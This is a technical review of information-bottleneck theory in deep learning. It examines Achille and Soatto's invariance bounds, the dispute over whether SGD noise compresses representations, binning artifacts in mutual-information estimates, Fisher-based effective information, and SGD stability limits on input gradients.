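The trade-off between keeping information about the label and discarding the rest was studied before deep learning. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to compress a signal x while preserving its information about another variable y. In their example, a transcript of speech preserves the words but has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave. They proposed choosing the code z that minimises I(z;x) − βI(z;y), where β sets how much weight to give the information about y.

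Achille and Soatto put the β on the other term and minimise

H(y|z) + β I(z;x)

so that for them a larger β means more compression. H(y|z) is the uncertainty about the label given z, and the ordinary cross-entropy loss is an estimate of it. The second term is an added penalty.

In the four-bit example, keeping the label adds a penalty of β and removes one bit of uncertainty, so it is worthwhile when β is below 1. Keeping a nuisance bit adds the same penalty but removes no uncertainty, so it is never worthwhile. Any β between 0 and 1 therefore gives a representation that contains only the label. With real data, a positive β may also remove some information about the label, and the representation becomes sufficient and minimal only in the limit as β approaches zero.

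The penalty I(z;x) is hard to compute for a large network. *Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) made it tractable by multiplying each activation by random noise whose strength the network calculates separately for every input. Ordinary dropout is a special case of this method. For ReLU units, the penalty reduces to minus the logarithm of the noise strength, plus a constant, so it rises as the noise falls. Training therefore lowers the noise only where a cleaner signal improves the classification enough to outweigh the higher penalty.

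To test whether this removes a nuisance from the hidden layers, they pasted handwritten digits over CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. They then trained a second network to identify the digit from the first network's representation. As β rose, the second network made more errors, while the first became more accurate because it overfitted less. This is more direct evidence about features than the accuracy tests of shaped noise and dropout. But the noise was still on when the second network identified the digit, so its errors could have increased because the features depended less on the digit or because the noise obscured it.

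In a similar test, each image contained one digit among 21 distractors. With a small β, information about the distractors reached the upper layers. With a larger β, the layers dropped this information as soon as each unit covered enough of the image to tell a distractor from a digit.

### What stacking layers can and cannot do

Achille and Soatto draw two conclusions about architecture, the first about bottlenecks. Suppose a layer z₁ feeds a layer z₂ through a connection that passes only part of z₁'s information about the input. If z₂ is still sufficient, then I(z₂;n) ≤ I(z₁;z₂) − I(x;y), so a tighter connection lowers the limit on how much information z₂ can contain about the nuisance n. Pooling tightens the connection by giving z₂ fewer units, and dropout does so by adding noise.

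Adding noise to a layer limits its information more reliably than making it narrow. If a unit's signal has variance 15 and the Gaussian noise added to it has variance 1, the unit can transmit at most ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. If it must convey a one-bit label, at most one bit is left for the nuisance. Without noise or rounding, one unit could carry a whole photograph, because a single real number can encode all the pixels, as in the proof about labels and nuisances. A narrow layer of real-valued units therefore limits information only to the extent that its precision is limited.

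The second conclusion, Proposition 3.5, is the theoretical case for depth. In a plain stack, each layer receives the input only through the layer below, so it cannot contain information about the input that the layer below lacks. I(z;n) therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next. If the last layer is sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as every layer before it.

This orders the layers within one trained network but does not compare deep networks with shallow ones. A two-layer network could discard all three nuisance bits in its second layer, while a twenty-layer one could pass all four bits to its last layer. Achille and Soatto warn against concluding that more layers are always better, because the result assumes that training has produced a sufficient last layer, which becomes harder as networks grow. In residual networks, where shortcuts carry activations past some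 layers, the ordering holds between blocks but not between individual layers.

The ordering also concerns only the amount of information, not how easy it is to use. Suppose one layer contains the label y and a bit that is 1 when y and the nuisance bit n₁ differ. The next layer can use these to compute n₁, then output y and n₁. Both layers contain the same information, but a linear classifier can read n₁ only from the second. A nuisance can therefore become more prominent with depth when measured with linear classifiers or distances between features, without contradicting the theorem.

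### From noise in the weights to information in the activations

Achille and Soatto use the weights to explain why training would limit information. They treat training as a random process that turns a dataset D into weights w, so the mutual information I(w;D) measures how much information the weights contain about the dataset.

They limit this information to prevent overfitting. A network can reduce its training loss by memorising individual labels, and the information this takes grows in proportion to the number of examples. Learning the process that generates the data takes an amount that stays below a fixed limit. They therefore train with the loss

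cross-entropy + β I(w;D)

which has the form of an information bottleneck, but for the weights.

To make I(w;D) computable, they multiply each weight by log-normal noise with mean 1 and variance e^α − 1. The standard deviation of the noise is about 32% of the weight at α = 0.1 and about 131% at α = 1. With a prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely for a weight, the information is at most −½ Σ log αᵢ plus an arbitrary constant. Doubling the α of one weight lowers this bound by about 0.35 nats, or half a bit. Because the constant is arbitrary, only differences in the bound are meaningful.

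Weight noise also makes the activations noisy. In a linear layer z = Wx, each unit adds up many inputs, each multiplied by its own noisy weight. Larger inputs produce proportionally more noise, so the ratio of signal variance to noise variance depends only on α and is 1/(e^α − 1). Putting this ratio into the formula for a noisy channel, ½ log(1 + signal/noise), gives the information per unit:

g(α) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α))

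This is about 1.18 nats at α = 0.1 and 0.23 nats at α = 1. Proposition 5.2 states that

g(α) ≤ (I(x;z) + TC(z)) / dim(z) ≤ g(α) + c

where dim(z) is the number of units and c is a correction of at most 1 that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. TC(z), the total correlation, measures how far the units are from being independent of one another. It is never negative, so the upper limit also applies to I(x;z) alone.

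Achille and Soatto call g an increasing function, but it falls as α rises. Their argument survives, because more weight noise means less information in the weights, so g does increase with I(w;D). (They relate the two by α = exp(−I(W;D)/dim(W)). Their own formula for the information implies a factor of 2 in the exponent, which also leaves the direction unchanged.)

The result assumes that the layer is linear and that the noise is log-normal and independent for each weight. The distribution of each unit, both overall and for a given input, must be close to Gaussian, which is reasonable when a unit adds up many inputs. The inputs must be uncorrelated and must not have very heavy tails. Image networks violate at least two of these conditions, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position. The published proof derives only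 the upper limit, but the argument uses only that limit. The lower limit can fail when the inputs do not average to zero. For example, an input that never changes carries no information, whatever the value of α.

The upper limit extends to a stack of layers because a nonlinear function such as ReLU cannot add information. Corollary 5.3 bounds the information in the last layer by the smallest value of dim(z_k)(g(α_k) + 1) over the layers below it. One sufficiently narrow and noisy layer therefore limits the information in every layer above it, and adding a layer without changing the others cannot raise the bound. But because of the "+ 1", the bound never falls below one nat per unit in the narrowest layer. In a network with hundreds of units per layer, the bound still allows a lot of information about nuisances. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the bound for several layers may be loose.

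Reducing the information in the weights also does not necessarily make them insensitive to the nuisance. In the two-input model with x₂ zero in every training example, noise on w₂ does not worsen the fit, so the penalty raises its α without limit, and the noisy output contains less and less information about x₂. But the penalty does not depend on the underlying weight that the noise multiplies, which stays at 0.5. If someone then switches the noise off to use the network, an input with x₂ = 2 again gives an output that is off by 1.

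After ordinary training, the weights are fixed, so z is a deterministic function of x and the noise in these formulas is absent. This objection became central to the later dispute.

### Flat minima and the appeal to SGD

Most people train networks without an information penalty. To apply the theory to these networks, Achille and Soatto argue that flat minima have low information and that SGD favours flat minima.

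The first claim follows from asking how much noise each weight can tolerate. At a minimum of the loss, let Hᵢᵢ be the curvature of the loss along weight ŵᵢ. Noise of strength αᵢ raises the loss by about αᵢŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ and reduces the information penalty by (β/2) log αᵢ. The best balance is

αᵢ = β / (2ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ)

If the curvature is 100 times smaller, the weight can tolerate 100 times as much noise and stores 2.3 nats less. Summing over all K weights gives the bound in Proposition 4.3, which the paper's appendix derives as

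I(w;D) ≤ ½K [log ‖ŵ‖² + log ‖H‖∗ − log(K²β/2)]

Here ‖ŵ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖H‖∗ is the total curvature, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues at the minimum.

But a sharp solution can also have low information. In a ReLU network, one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing the output. This changes the curvature along each weight, so it can make a minimum look sharper or flatter. Information is a better measure than flatness in this respect, because the rescaling does not change the product ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, and so does not change how much noise each weight tolerates relative to its size.

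For the second claim, Achille and Soatto rely on a companion paper. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, replace the separate steps of SGD with a continuous random motion, like that of a particle that rolls downhill while molecules jostle it. Its temperature is T = η/(2b), half the ratio that sets the strength of SGD noise. After a long time, the weights settle into a distribution ρ that minimises

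E[Φ(w)] − T · H(ρ)

where H(ρ) is the entropy of the distribution and Φ is a function of the weights called the potential. The first term favours weights with low potential, and the second favours spreading out. A spread-out distribution pins the weights down less precisely, which is the connection to low information.

In the simplest case, the potential is the training loss. Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys along one weight, with curvatures 1 and 100. The weight can wander ten times as far in the flatter valley, so in the long run SGD spends ten times as long there.

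But Chaudhari and Soatto prove that the potential equals the loss if and only if the gradient noise is isotropic and does not change with the weights. They also measured the noise in three small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR images and found it far from isotropic. The rank of its covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the noise acts, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. They show that with such noise, the places where SGD is most likely to be are not the minima of the loss. The weights can instead circulate in closed loops, even around a saddle point. This is a problem for Achille and Soatto, whose result about flatness assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss.

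The theorem also assumes that a steady distribution exists and is unique, and that the part of the motion not explained by the potential only circulates probability, without gathering it in some places and draining it from others. The two-input model with x₂ always zero has no unique steady distribution, because w₂ never moves and every starting value leads to a different final distribution. A network that fits its data perfectly may also lack one, since SGD noise may vanish there, as Ziyin and colleagues pointed out. Chaudhari and Soatto add that in practice people train networks for only a few epochs and in discrete steps, and they leave closing this gap between theory and practice to future work.

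Each paper cites the other for the part it does not prove. Achille and Soatto cite Chaudhari and Soatto for SGD's preference for low information, who in turn cite the invariance argument to conclude that SGD naturally produces invariant representations. Neither paper proves a link between batch size and I(z;n).

More recent papers keep the comparison with thermodynamics. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes SGD at a fixed learning rate as minimising the expected training loss minus temperature times entropy, where the temperature rises with the learning rate. The training loss here takes the place of the potential. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) repeats that the potential equals the training loss only when the noise is isotropic. It also notes that the free-energy work defines temperature empirically,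 as the function of the learning rate that makes the formula fit.

### Experiments with an explicit penalty

Achille and Soatto's main test of invariance used MNIST digits, each with ten 4×4 squares added at random positions as the nuisance. They trained a convolutional network to recognise the digits, with multiplicative noise on the weights of every layer except the first and last, and repeated this for different values of β, the strength of the information penalty. The representation z was the last convolutional layer before classification.

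To estimate I(z;n), they trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell whether a representation and a pattern of squares matched. In matching pairs the representation came from a digit with those squares, and in the rest it came from an unrelated image. The discriminator's output for a pair gives an estimate of log[p(z|n)/p(z)], and averaging these estimates over matching pairs gives an estimate of I(z;n).

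As β rose and the information in the weights fell, the estimate of I(z;n) fell too, while the information about the digit stayed constant. The theory predicts this pattern, which here appeared in a hidden layer. Achille and Soatto say that the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate. It could also be low because the discriminator failed to find squares that the representation still contained, and finding them may become harder as the weights become noisier.

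The theoretical bound is too loose to explain the size of the effect. The representation has 7 × 7 × 192 = 9,408 units, so at α = 1 even g(α) without the correction allows about 2,200 nats of information. The positions of ten squares that lie wholly inside a 28-by-28 image amount to at most 64 nats, so the representation could record every position exactly and still satisfy the bound. The bound correctly predicts the direction of the change, but the measured invariance must come from something more specific, presumably the way training distributes noise among the weights.

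In a less formal test, they trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces, such as hair colour and expression, and used a generative network to reconstruct each face from the representation. As β increased, the reconstructions kept the attributes, but their backgrounds and hairstyles became more arbitrary.

Another experiment tested the link between information in the weights and memorisation. If the labels of CIFAR-10 images are random, a network can fit them only by memorising them. With ten classes, memorising one label reduces the loss by log 10 = 2.30 nats and adds at least as much information to the weights. The training objective adds a penalty of β for each nat of this information, so memorising improves the objective when β is below 1 but not when it is above 1. In the experiment, small versions of standard networks switched sharply from fitting almost all the random labels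 to fitting almost none at a β close to 1, across several architectures and dataset sizes. In a related test, fitting completely random labels required about 3 nats more per example, which is near the predicted 2.30. With real labels, the network fitted the data without memorising it over a wide range of β above 1.

These experiments support the theory for networks trained with weight noise and an explicit penalty. They do not test SGD, because neither varies the noise that SGD itself produces. In the random-label runs, Achille and Soatto used a large batch of 500 to minimise that noise. Even so, they claim in a question-and-answer appendix that minimising cross-entropy with SGD leads to the same solution as the explicit penalty.

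### Does a smaller batch reduce the information?

Two later papers varied the batch size directly, but measured information in the weights rather than invariance. Achille and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Smaller batches gave a much lower Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the predicted probabilities. In a well-trained network, it also approximates the curvature of the loss. They also built a one-parameter model with many equally good minima of different sharpness, in which smaller batches retained less information than full-batch gradient descent.

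That small model's actual mutual information with the dataset was about 4 nats, while the estimate based on curvature was between 4,000 and 5,000. The estimate moved in the same direction as the actual value, but it is a very loose upper bound.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, estimated the information in the weights from how far training had moved them, counting movement more heavily in directions where the loss is sensitive. With the learning rate and number of updates fixed, the information was lowest at a batch size of 16 and higher for both smaller and larger batches. If only the ratio η/b mattered, the information should have kept falling as the batch shrank. The comparison is confounded, however, because networks trained on smaller batches saw fewer examples in the same number of updates.

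Achille and colleagues also weakened the original claim about activations. They acknowledge that one can often reconstruct an image from the last layer of a trained classifier, so its activations cannot be minimal. They replace I(z;x) with effective information, the information about the input that would remain in the activations if one perturbed the weights by about as much as the loss tolerates. Using approximations that hold for small perturbations, they show that effective information falls as the Fisher information falls. They also write that no one had yet formally connected SGD noise to the noise that the theory assumes in the weights or activations.

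Under the new definition, a representation can be effectively invariant to clutter and still contain detailed information about it, as long as the perturbation would destroy that information. The trained classifier doesn't use this information, but a new classifier might.

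## The dispute over whether SGD noise compresses representations

If SGD noise makes a network discard information about its input, that information should decrease during training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported such a decrease in the hidden layers of a small network and attributed it to the noise. Later experiments reproduced the decrease without SGD noise, and also showed that it could disappear when the information was measured differently. More importantly for invariance, work on the dispute showed that a network can lose information about irrelevant parts of the input while its total information about the input rises.

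### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network took 12 binary digits as input, so there were only 4,096 possible inputs. The label was a single binary digit that the input almost completely determined. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used the tanh activation function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They trained the network with SGD from 50 random starting points, with no penalty on the weights.

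To estimate the information in a layer z, they divided the range of each activation into 30 equal bins and computed the mutual information between the input x and the resulting pattern of bins over all 4,096 inputs. This estimate is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits if every input gives a different pattern, and about 1 bit if the layer has only one pattern for each label y. They then plotted each layer as a point on what they called the information plane, with I(x;z) on the horizontal axis and I(z;y) on the vertical axis, and followed the points through training.

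During the fitting phase, which lasted the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. They then lost information about the input for thousands of epochs, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase. When the training set contained 85% of the inputs, the layers mostly kept gaining information about the label during compression, but when it contained 5%, they lost information about the label too.

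When training switched phases at around epoch 350, the gradient's fluctuations from batch to batch went from much smaller than its average to much larger. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this noise then moves the weights at random among settings with low training error, until their distribution has the highest entropy that this error allows. They claimed that this also maximises H(x|z), the uncertainty about the input that remains once z is known. Since I(x;z) = H(x) − H(x|z) and H(x) is fixed, the layer would end up with as little information about the input as the training error allows.

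They used the same argument to explain why depth helps. In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so the number of steps grows exponentially with the amount of information to remove. In suitable units, removing 10 units of information in one layer takes about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 steps, while five layers that remove 2 units each take about 5e² ≈ 37. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer still predicted the labels poorly after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers predicted them well within 400. But the deeper network also had more weights and could compute more complicated functions, so the comparison does not show that diffusion caused the speed-up.

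### Why the estimate depends on the bins

The network contains no bins and no noise, so x determines z. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain why the true mutual information then cannot show two phases. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, different inputs almost always give different activations, so z identifies the input exactly. For finitely many inputs, I(x;z) equals H(x), which is 12 bits here whatever the weights are. For continuous inputs, I(x;z) is infinite. Neither value changes during training, so any rise and fall in the estimate comes from changes in how the activations are spread over the bins.

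In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this with a single neuron. Its input x is normally distributed with variance 1, and its activation, tanh(wx), is again sorted into 30 bins.

| Weight w | Where the activations fall | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A few bins near the middle | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | Almost evenly over all 30 bins | 4.9 bits |
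| 10 | Mostly in the two end bins | 2.0 bits |
| Very large | Almost entirely in the two end bins | Close to 1 bit |

The weights in Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network grew considerably during training. In the single neuron, a growing weight makes the estimate rise and then fall, even though one can recover x exactly from the activation at every weight in the table. For a ReLU neuron, half the inputs land in the bin that contains zero and the rest spread over more and more fixed-width bins as the weight grows, so the estimate only rises.

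The choice of bins matters just as much in the full network. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in the input to tanh instead of its output, most layers of the tanh network no longer compressed. When they made the bins as fine as the computer's number format allows, most layers stayed at 12 bits of information throughout training. Only the narrowest layers near the output lost information, and only near the end.

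The original binned measurement did detect a real effect, however, which was the clustering of inputs with the same label. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe 2019 experiments on networks with Gaussian noise in every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. The information fell during training because the activations for inputs with the same label moved closer together until the noise blurred the differences between them. The same clustering occurs in ordinary networks. It is related to invariance, since photographs of cats against different backgrounds get more similar activations. But clustering concerns the distances between activations, and a network can cluster its inputs without losing any information about them.

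### Compression without SGD noise

Saxe and colleagues repeated the original experiment with its own code and found the same compression. When they then replaced tanh with ReLU, the networks still learned the task well, but their information about the input rose throughout training. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under a different estimator, which treats the activations as if they contained Gaussian noise of a fixed strength. Softsign, which levels off at both ends like tanh but more gradually, gave modest compression, while softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gave none.

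"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" (Saxe et al., 2018) tested the role of SGD noise by comparing SGD on single examples with full-batch gradient descent. The tanh networks compressed about as much with either method, so SGD noise was not necessary for their compression. The ReLU networks did not compress with either method. The gradients also went from drift to diffusion in networks that never compressed, so a diffusion phase was not sufficient for compression.

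Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. The entropy of the weights describes how the final weights vary between training runs, whereas H(x|z) describes uncertainty about the input to one trained network. Increasing the first need not increase the second. Suppose half of all runs end with w = 1 and half with w = −1, and the activation is wx. The weights have one bit of entropy, but in every run the activation determines x exactly.

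*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives more direct evidence about what the noise does in linear networks. It treats training as a continuous random process and derives the exact covariance of the SGD noise. The noise mainly changes how long each stage of learning takes, and the network still learns the components of the task in the same order. Unless the labels are noisy, the long-run distribution of the weights shrinks to a single point, which matches the solution that gradient descent reaches without noise. No random motion then remains to drive a lasting diffusion phase.

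Compression also did not predict how well a network did on new data. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the inputs compressed strongly but still overfitted. Linear networks did not compress, and they generalised well in one setting and badly in another.

### Losing irrelevant information while total information rises

These experiments measured I(x;z), the information about the whole input, but invariance depends on I(z;n), the information about the nuisance alone. In their last experiment, Saxe and colleagues measured the two separately in a linear network with 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 did not. To keep the information finite, they calculated it as if the hidden activations contained Gaussian noise. The total information about the input showed no compression phase. The information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning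 to use the relevant ones.

The two-input model, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and nuisance x₂, reproduces the main effect without any SGD noise. Let both inputs be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and calculate the information as if the output had added noise of variance 1. The total information is then ½ log₂(1 + w₁² + w₂²), and the information about x₂ is

I(z;x₂) = ½ log₂[(1 + w₁² + w₂²) / (1 + w₁²)]

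If training starts at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.5, the total information is 0.17 bits, of which 0.16 bits is about x₂. Gradient descent takes w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0, which raises the total to 0.5 bits and reduces the information about x₂ to zero.

A network can therefore become invariant without a compression phase. This is consistent with Achille and Soatto's inequality, which caps the information about the nuisance at the surplus in I(z;x) but allows it to be lower. Saxe and colleagues trained this network with batches of five, so their experiment does not rule out a contribution from SGD noise, although the two-input model does not need that noise.

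### Conflicting measurements

Fixed bins can also hide compression. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activation in ReLU networks could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If the largest activation across all layers and epochs sets the bin width, nearly all the activations in a layer with much smaller values fall into the lowest bin. They therefore chose new bin edges for every layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct values.

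With these adaptive bins, some ReLU networks trained on the original task compressed, others only gained information, and some did neither, depending on their random starting weights. The average information over 50 starts hardly changed. L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights, made the average ReLU network compress strongly, mostly late in training. Smaller activations alone cannot explain this, because halving every activation in a layer would leave the contents of adaptive bins unchanged. Chelombiev and colleagues did not vary the SGD noise. They found that compression in the output layer was associated with higher accuracy, but compression in the hidden layers was not.

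Li and Liu (2019), in *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, found no compression in convolutional networks with tanh on 10,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, which seems to contradict even the earlier result for tanh. But their estimates for the convolutional layers were log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, the highest value that 10,000 images allow. When a layer has thousands of activations, each image gets its own binned pattern even if the activations for two images are very similar. The estimates therefore could not have detected clustering in those layers, and are weak evidence that none occurred.

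Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided having to choose bins by training networks whose measured activations are either 0 or 1. The information in such a layer is finite and equals the entropy of its activation patterns, but estimating it still takes many examples. They calculated that 10,000 images are enough for a layer of about ten neurons, and that in wider layers the estimate approaches the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the true value.

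They trained 375 networks on four datasets and measured mainly layers of ten neurons or fewer. In a large majority of experiments, the information ended at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on MNIST, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests it had little more than one pattern for each digit. The network was 96.8% accurate, so this layer was close to a minimal sufficient representation and had little room for information about nuisances such as the slant of the handwriting.

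In the plotted training runs, the information was highest in the first epoch. Binned estimates for tanh networks show I(x;z) rising at first. This rise may therefore come from small starting weights, which put the activations in only a few bins, as in the first row of the table above.

Networks with more compression did not reliably perform better. Nothnagel and Geiger found that the rank correlation between a layer's final information and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86 across tasks and architectures. They point out that a layer can lose information because it drops irrelevant details or because it becomes less useful for the task. They trained all the networks with Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and used one batch size per dataset, so their results do not show that SGD noise caused the compression.

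Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, extended the information plane to language models, using saved checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open models. They scaled every activation vector to length one, which discards information about its original length, then compared it with a set of random directions and calculated how widely the vectors were spread over those directions. In most of the analysis, "the input" means only the current token (a word or piece of a word) or the last few tokens. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information about both the input and the output, then lost information about the input. The model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but did not compress afterwards.

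Conklin and colleagues found that, across 47 language models, the ratio of information about the output to information about the input had a correlation of 0.52 with performance on six benchmarks. This is a clearer link than the small networks showed. But they compared models and stages of training rather than batch sizes or learning rates, so SGD noise is only one possible cause of the compression. The compression they measured was a loss of information about which tokens the model had read, and some of that information may matter for the task.

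In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of a convolutional layer's own input a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output, rather than using mutual information. They tested nine networks trained on ImageNet. Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the recoverable share of the input's variance fell with depth in seven of the networks, from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last.

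Much of this loss comes from the architecture. A layer's input was harder to recover from its output when the output had few channels relative to the number of directions in which the input varied. To see what training added, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones, and the difference varied between networks. Giving a random layer the trained layer's singular values, which determine how strongly a layer amplifies different directions, tended to make its input harder to recover. Training can therefore add to the loss by amplifying some directions much more than others, but the study does not separate the effect of SGD noise from that of fitting the data.

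### Effective information

Achille and colleagues define an effective information that avoids choosing bins by adding Gaussian noise n to the network's weights. The noise has covariance βF⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix and β is a small number that sets the overall strength. A small change δ to the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities by an amount proportional to δᵀFδ, so the noise is strong in directions where the predictions barely respond and weak where they respond a lot. The effective information in a layer is I(x;zₙ), where zₙ is the layer's activations when the network runs with the noisy weights.

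To see how F affects this quantity, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. For small noise,

zₙ ≈ z + Jn

For a given input, zₙ is then approximately Gaussian, with mean z and covariance βJF⁻¹Jᵀ. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input. A small change δx in the input moves the mean of zₙ by Gδx, and how easily one can detect this depends on the size of the move relative to the noise. If one ignores the way the noise itself changes with x, the Fisher information that zₙ carries about the input is

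F(zₙ|x) = (1/β) Gᵀ (JF⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹ G

If F becomes four times smaller in every direction, the standard deviation of the noise in the activations doubles and F(zₙ|x) also becomes four times smaller. Lower Fisher information in the weights therefore means the noisy activations contain less information about the input.

Proposition 3.2 in the paper's main text has JFJᵀ where this formula has (JF⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹. The printed version does not follow from the covariance in the paper's appendix, and the two formulas can give very different values. Suppose an activation depends equally on two weights, so J = (1, 1), and F is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01. The printed formula gives about 100, while the derived one gives 1/(0.01 + 100), or about 0.01. Under the derived formula, one imprecise weight is enough to blur the activation, which fits the argument better. Both formulas give smaller values when F shrinks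 in every direction, so the paper's qualitative conclusion still holds.

A fall in the total Fisher information does not necessarily mean that the hidden layers hold less effective information about the input. Suppose the diagonal entries of F change from 100 and 1 to 50 and 2. The trace, their sum, falls from 101 to 52, but an activation that depends only on the second weight now has less noise, and its Fisher information about the input doubles. Achille and colleagues measured only the trace in the ResNet-18 experiment, where smaller batches gave lower Fisher information, so the result is consistent with lower effective information in the hidden layers but does not establish it.

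Converting F(zₙ|x) into an amount of effective information requires a further approximation, which assumes that the noisy activations nearly determine the input. Highly invariant representations don't satisfy this assumption. The resulting formula contains the logarithm of the determinant of F(zₙ|x). If a layer has fewer activations than the input has dimensions, the determinant is zero and the formula gives minus infinity, although mutual information is never negative. Effective information is still well defined for such a layer, but this formula can't be used to calculate it.

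### Whether SGD lowers the Fisher information

The remaining step is to show that SGD noise leads to weights with low Fisher information. Achille and colleagues use a formula from physics for the average time that a randomly moving particle takes to escape from a valley. Here the valley is a minimum w* of the loss L, and the lowest pass out of it is a saddle point wₛ. The expected escape time is

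E[τ] = (2π/|λ|) exp[(U(wₛ) − U(w*))/T], with U(w) = L(w) + (T/2) log |F(w)|

Here λ is the negative curvature at the saddle point, |F| is the determinant of F, and the temperature T is again proportional to η/b. Substituting U into the exponential gives

E[τ] = (2π/|λ|) · √(|F(wₛ)| / |F(w*)|) · exp[(L(wₛ) − L(w*))/T]

If the determinant of F at the minimum is 100 times larger, SGD escapes ten times sooner. The temperature has a stronger effect. With a barrier of 0.1 and T = 0.01, the exponential factor is about 22,000. Halving the batch size doubles T and reduces this factor to about 150.

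In the second form, the factor containing F does not depend on T, so among minima behind equal barriers, flat ones have the same relative advantage at every batch size. Smaller batches help because SGD may otherwise not have time to leave the first minimum it reaches. A higher temperature also makes differences in loss matter less relative to differences in flatness.

The formula assumes isotropic noise, and Achille and colleagues say that it does not apply to SGD. They rely instead on 2020 work by Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, who extended the escape argument to anisotropic noise, and on experiments in which noisier training ended in flatter minima. Neither resolves the objection by Ziyin and colleagues that SGD cannot escape a minimum where the noise vanishes, however sharp the minimum is. The stability of SGD's steps can also produce flatness, without any escape over a barrier.

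Achille and colleagues tested the idea on their one-parameter model, in which smaller batches left less information in the parameter θ. Each dataset consisted of N = 100 numbers scattered around a random mean, which the model estimated as φ(θ). The function φ takes the same value at several settings of θ and is steepest near θ = 0, so the loss has several equally good minima, with the sharpest ones near zero. SGD tended to end farther from zero when the batches were smaller. But noise in a single parameter has only one direction, so this test cannot show what anisotropic noise does. The model also has no hidden layer in which to measure invariance.

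Even if SGD lowers the Fisher information, the hidden features need not become invariant. Achille and colleagues concede that nothing forces the network to remove nuisance information that its classifier does not use. Low effective information is therefore closer to output invariance than to feature invariance, and even the output may be invariant only for inputs like the training data. In the two-input model with x₂ always zero, F is zero along w₂, so the response to x₂ counts as noise. But the actual network still responds to x₂, as it does after training with the weight-noise penalty.

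## SGD stability and how strongly the output responds to the input

The 2017 argument went from SGD noise to flat minima, then to low information in the weights, and finally to invariance. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, give a shorter argument that doesn't use mutual information. They show that SGD cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate and batch size, and that a flat minimum limits the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. Their result does not cover the network's hidden features.

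### From the weight gradient to the input gradient

The first layer of almost every network multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁. The output is then f(x) = F(W₁x), where F stands for the rest of the network. Let δ be the derivative of F with respect to W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to W₁ is δxᵀ, and the gradient with respect to x is W₁ᵀδ. The first has length ‖δ‖‖x‖. The second is no longer than ‖W₁‖‖δ‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the most that W₁ can stretch any vector. Therefore

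‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖

A small change in either the input x or W₁ alters W₁x. So if the output barely reacts to changes in W₁, it can't react much to changes in x either, unless W₁ is large or x is small.

Flatness enters through the size of the weight gradient. Take half the mean squared error over N examples as the loss, and let aᵢ be the gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to all the weights. The Hessian of the loss contains the products aᵢaᵢᵀ, plus second derivatives of f multiplied by the residuals. At a perfect fit the residuals are zero, so the total curvature, which is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, is

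(1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖²

Ma and Ying call this quantity the flatness, although it is larger at sharper minima. Since the gradient for W₁ is part of aᵢ, combining the two steps gives

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) · total curvature

The left side is the same mean squared input gradient that Bishop's input noise penalises.

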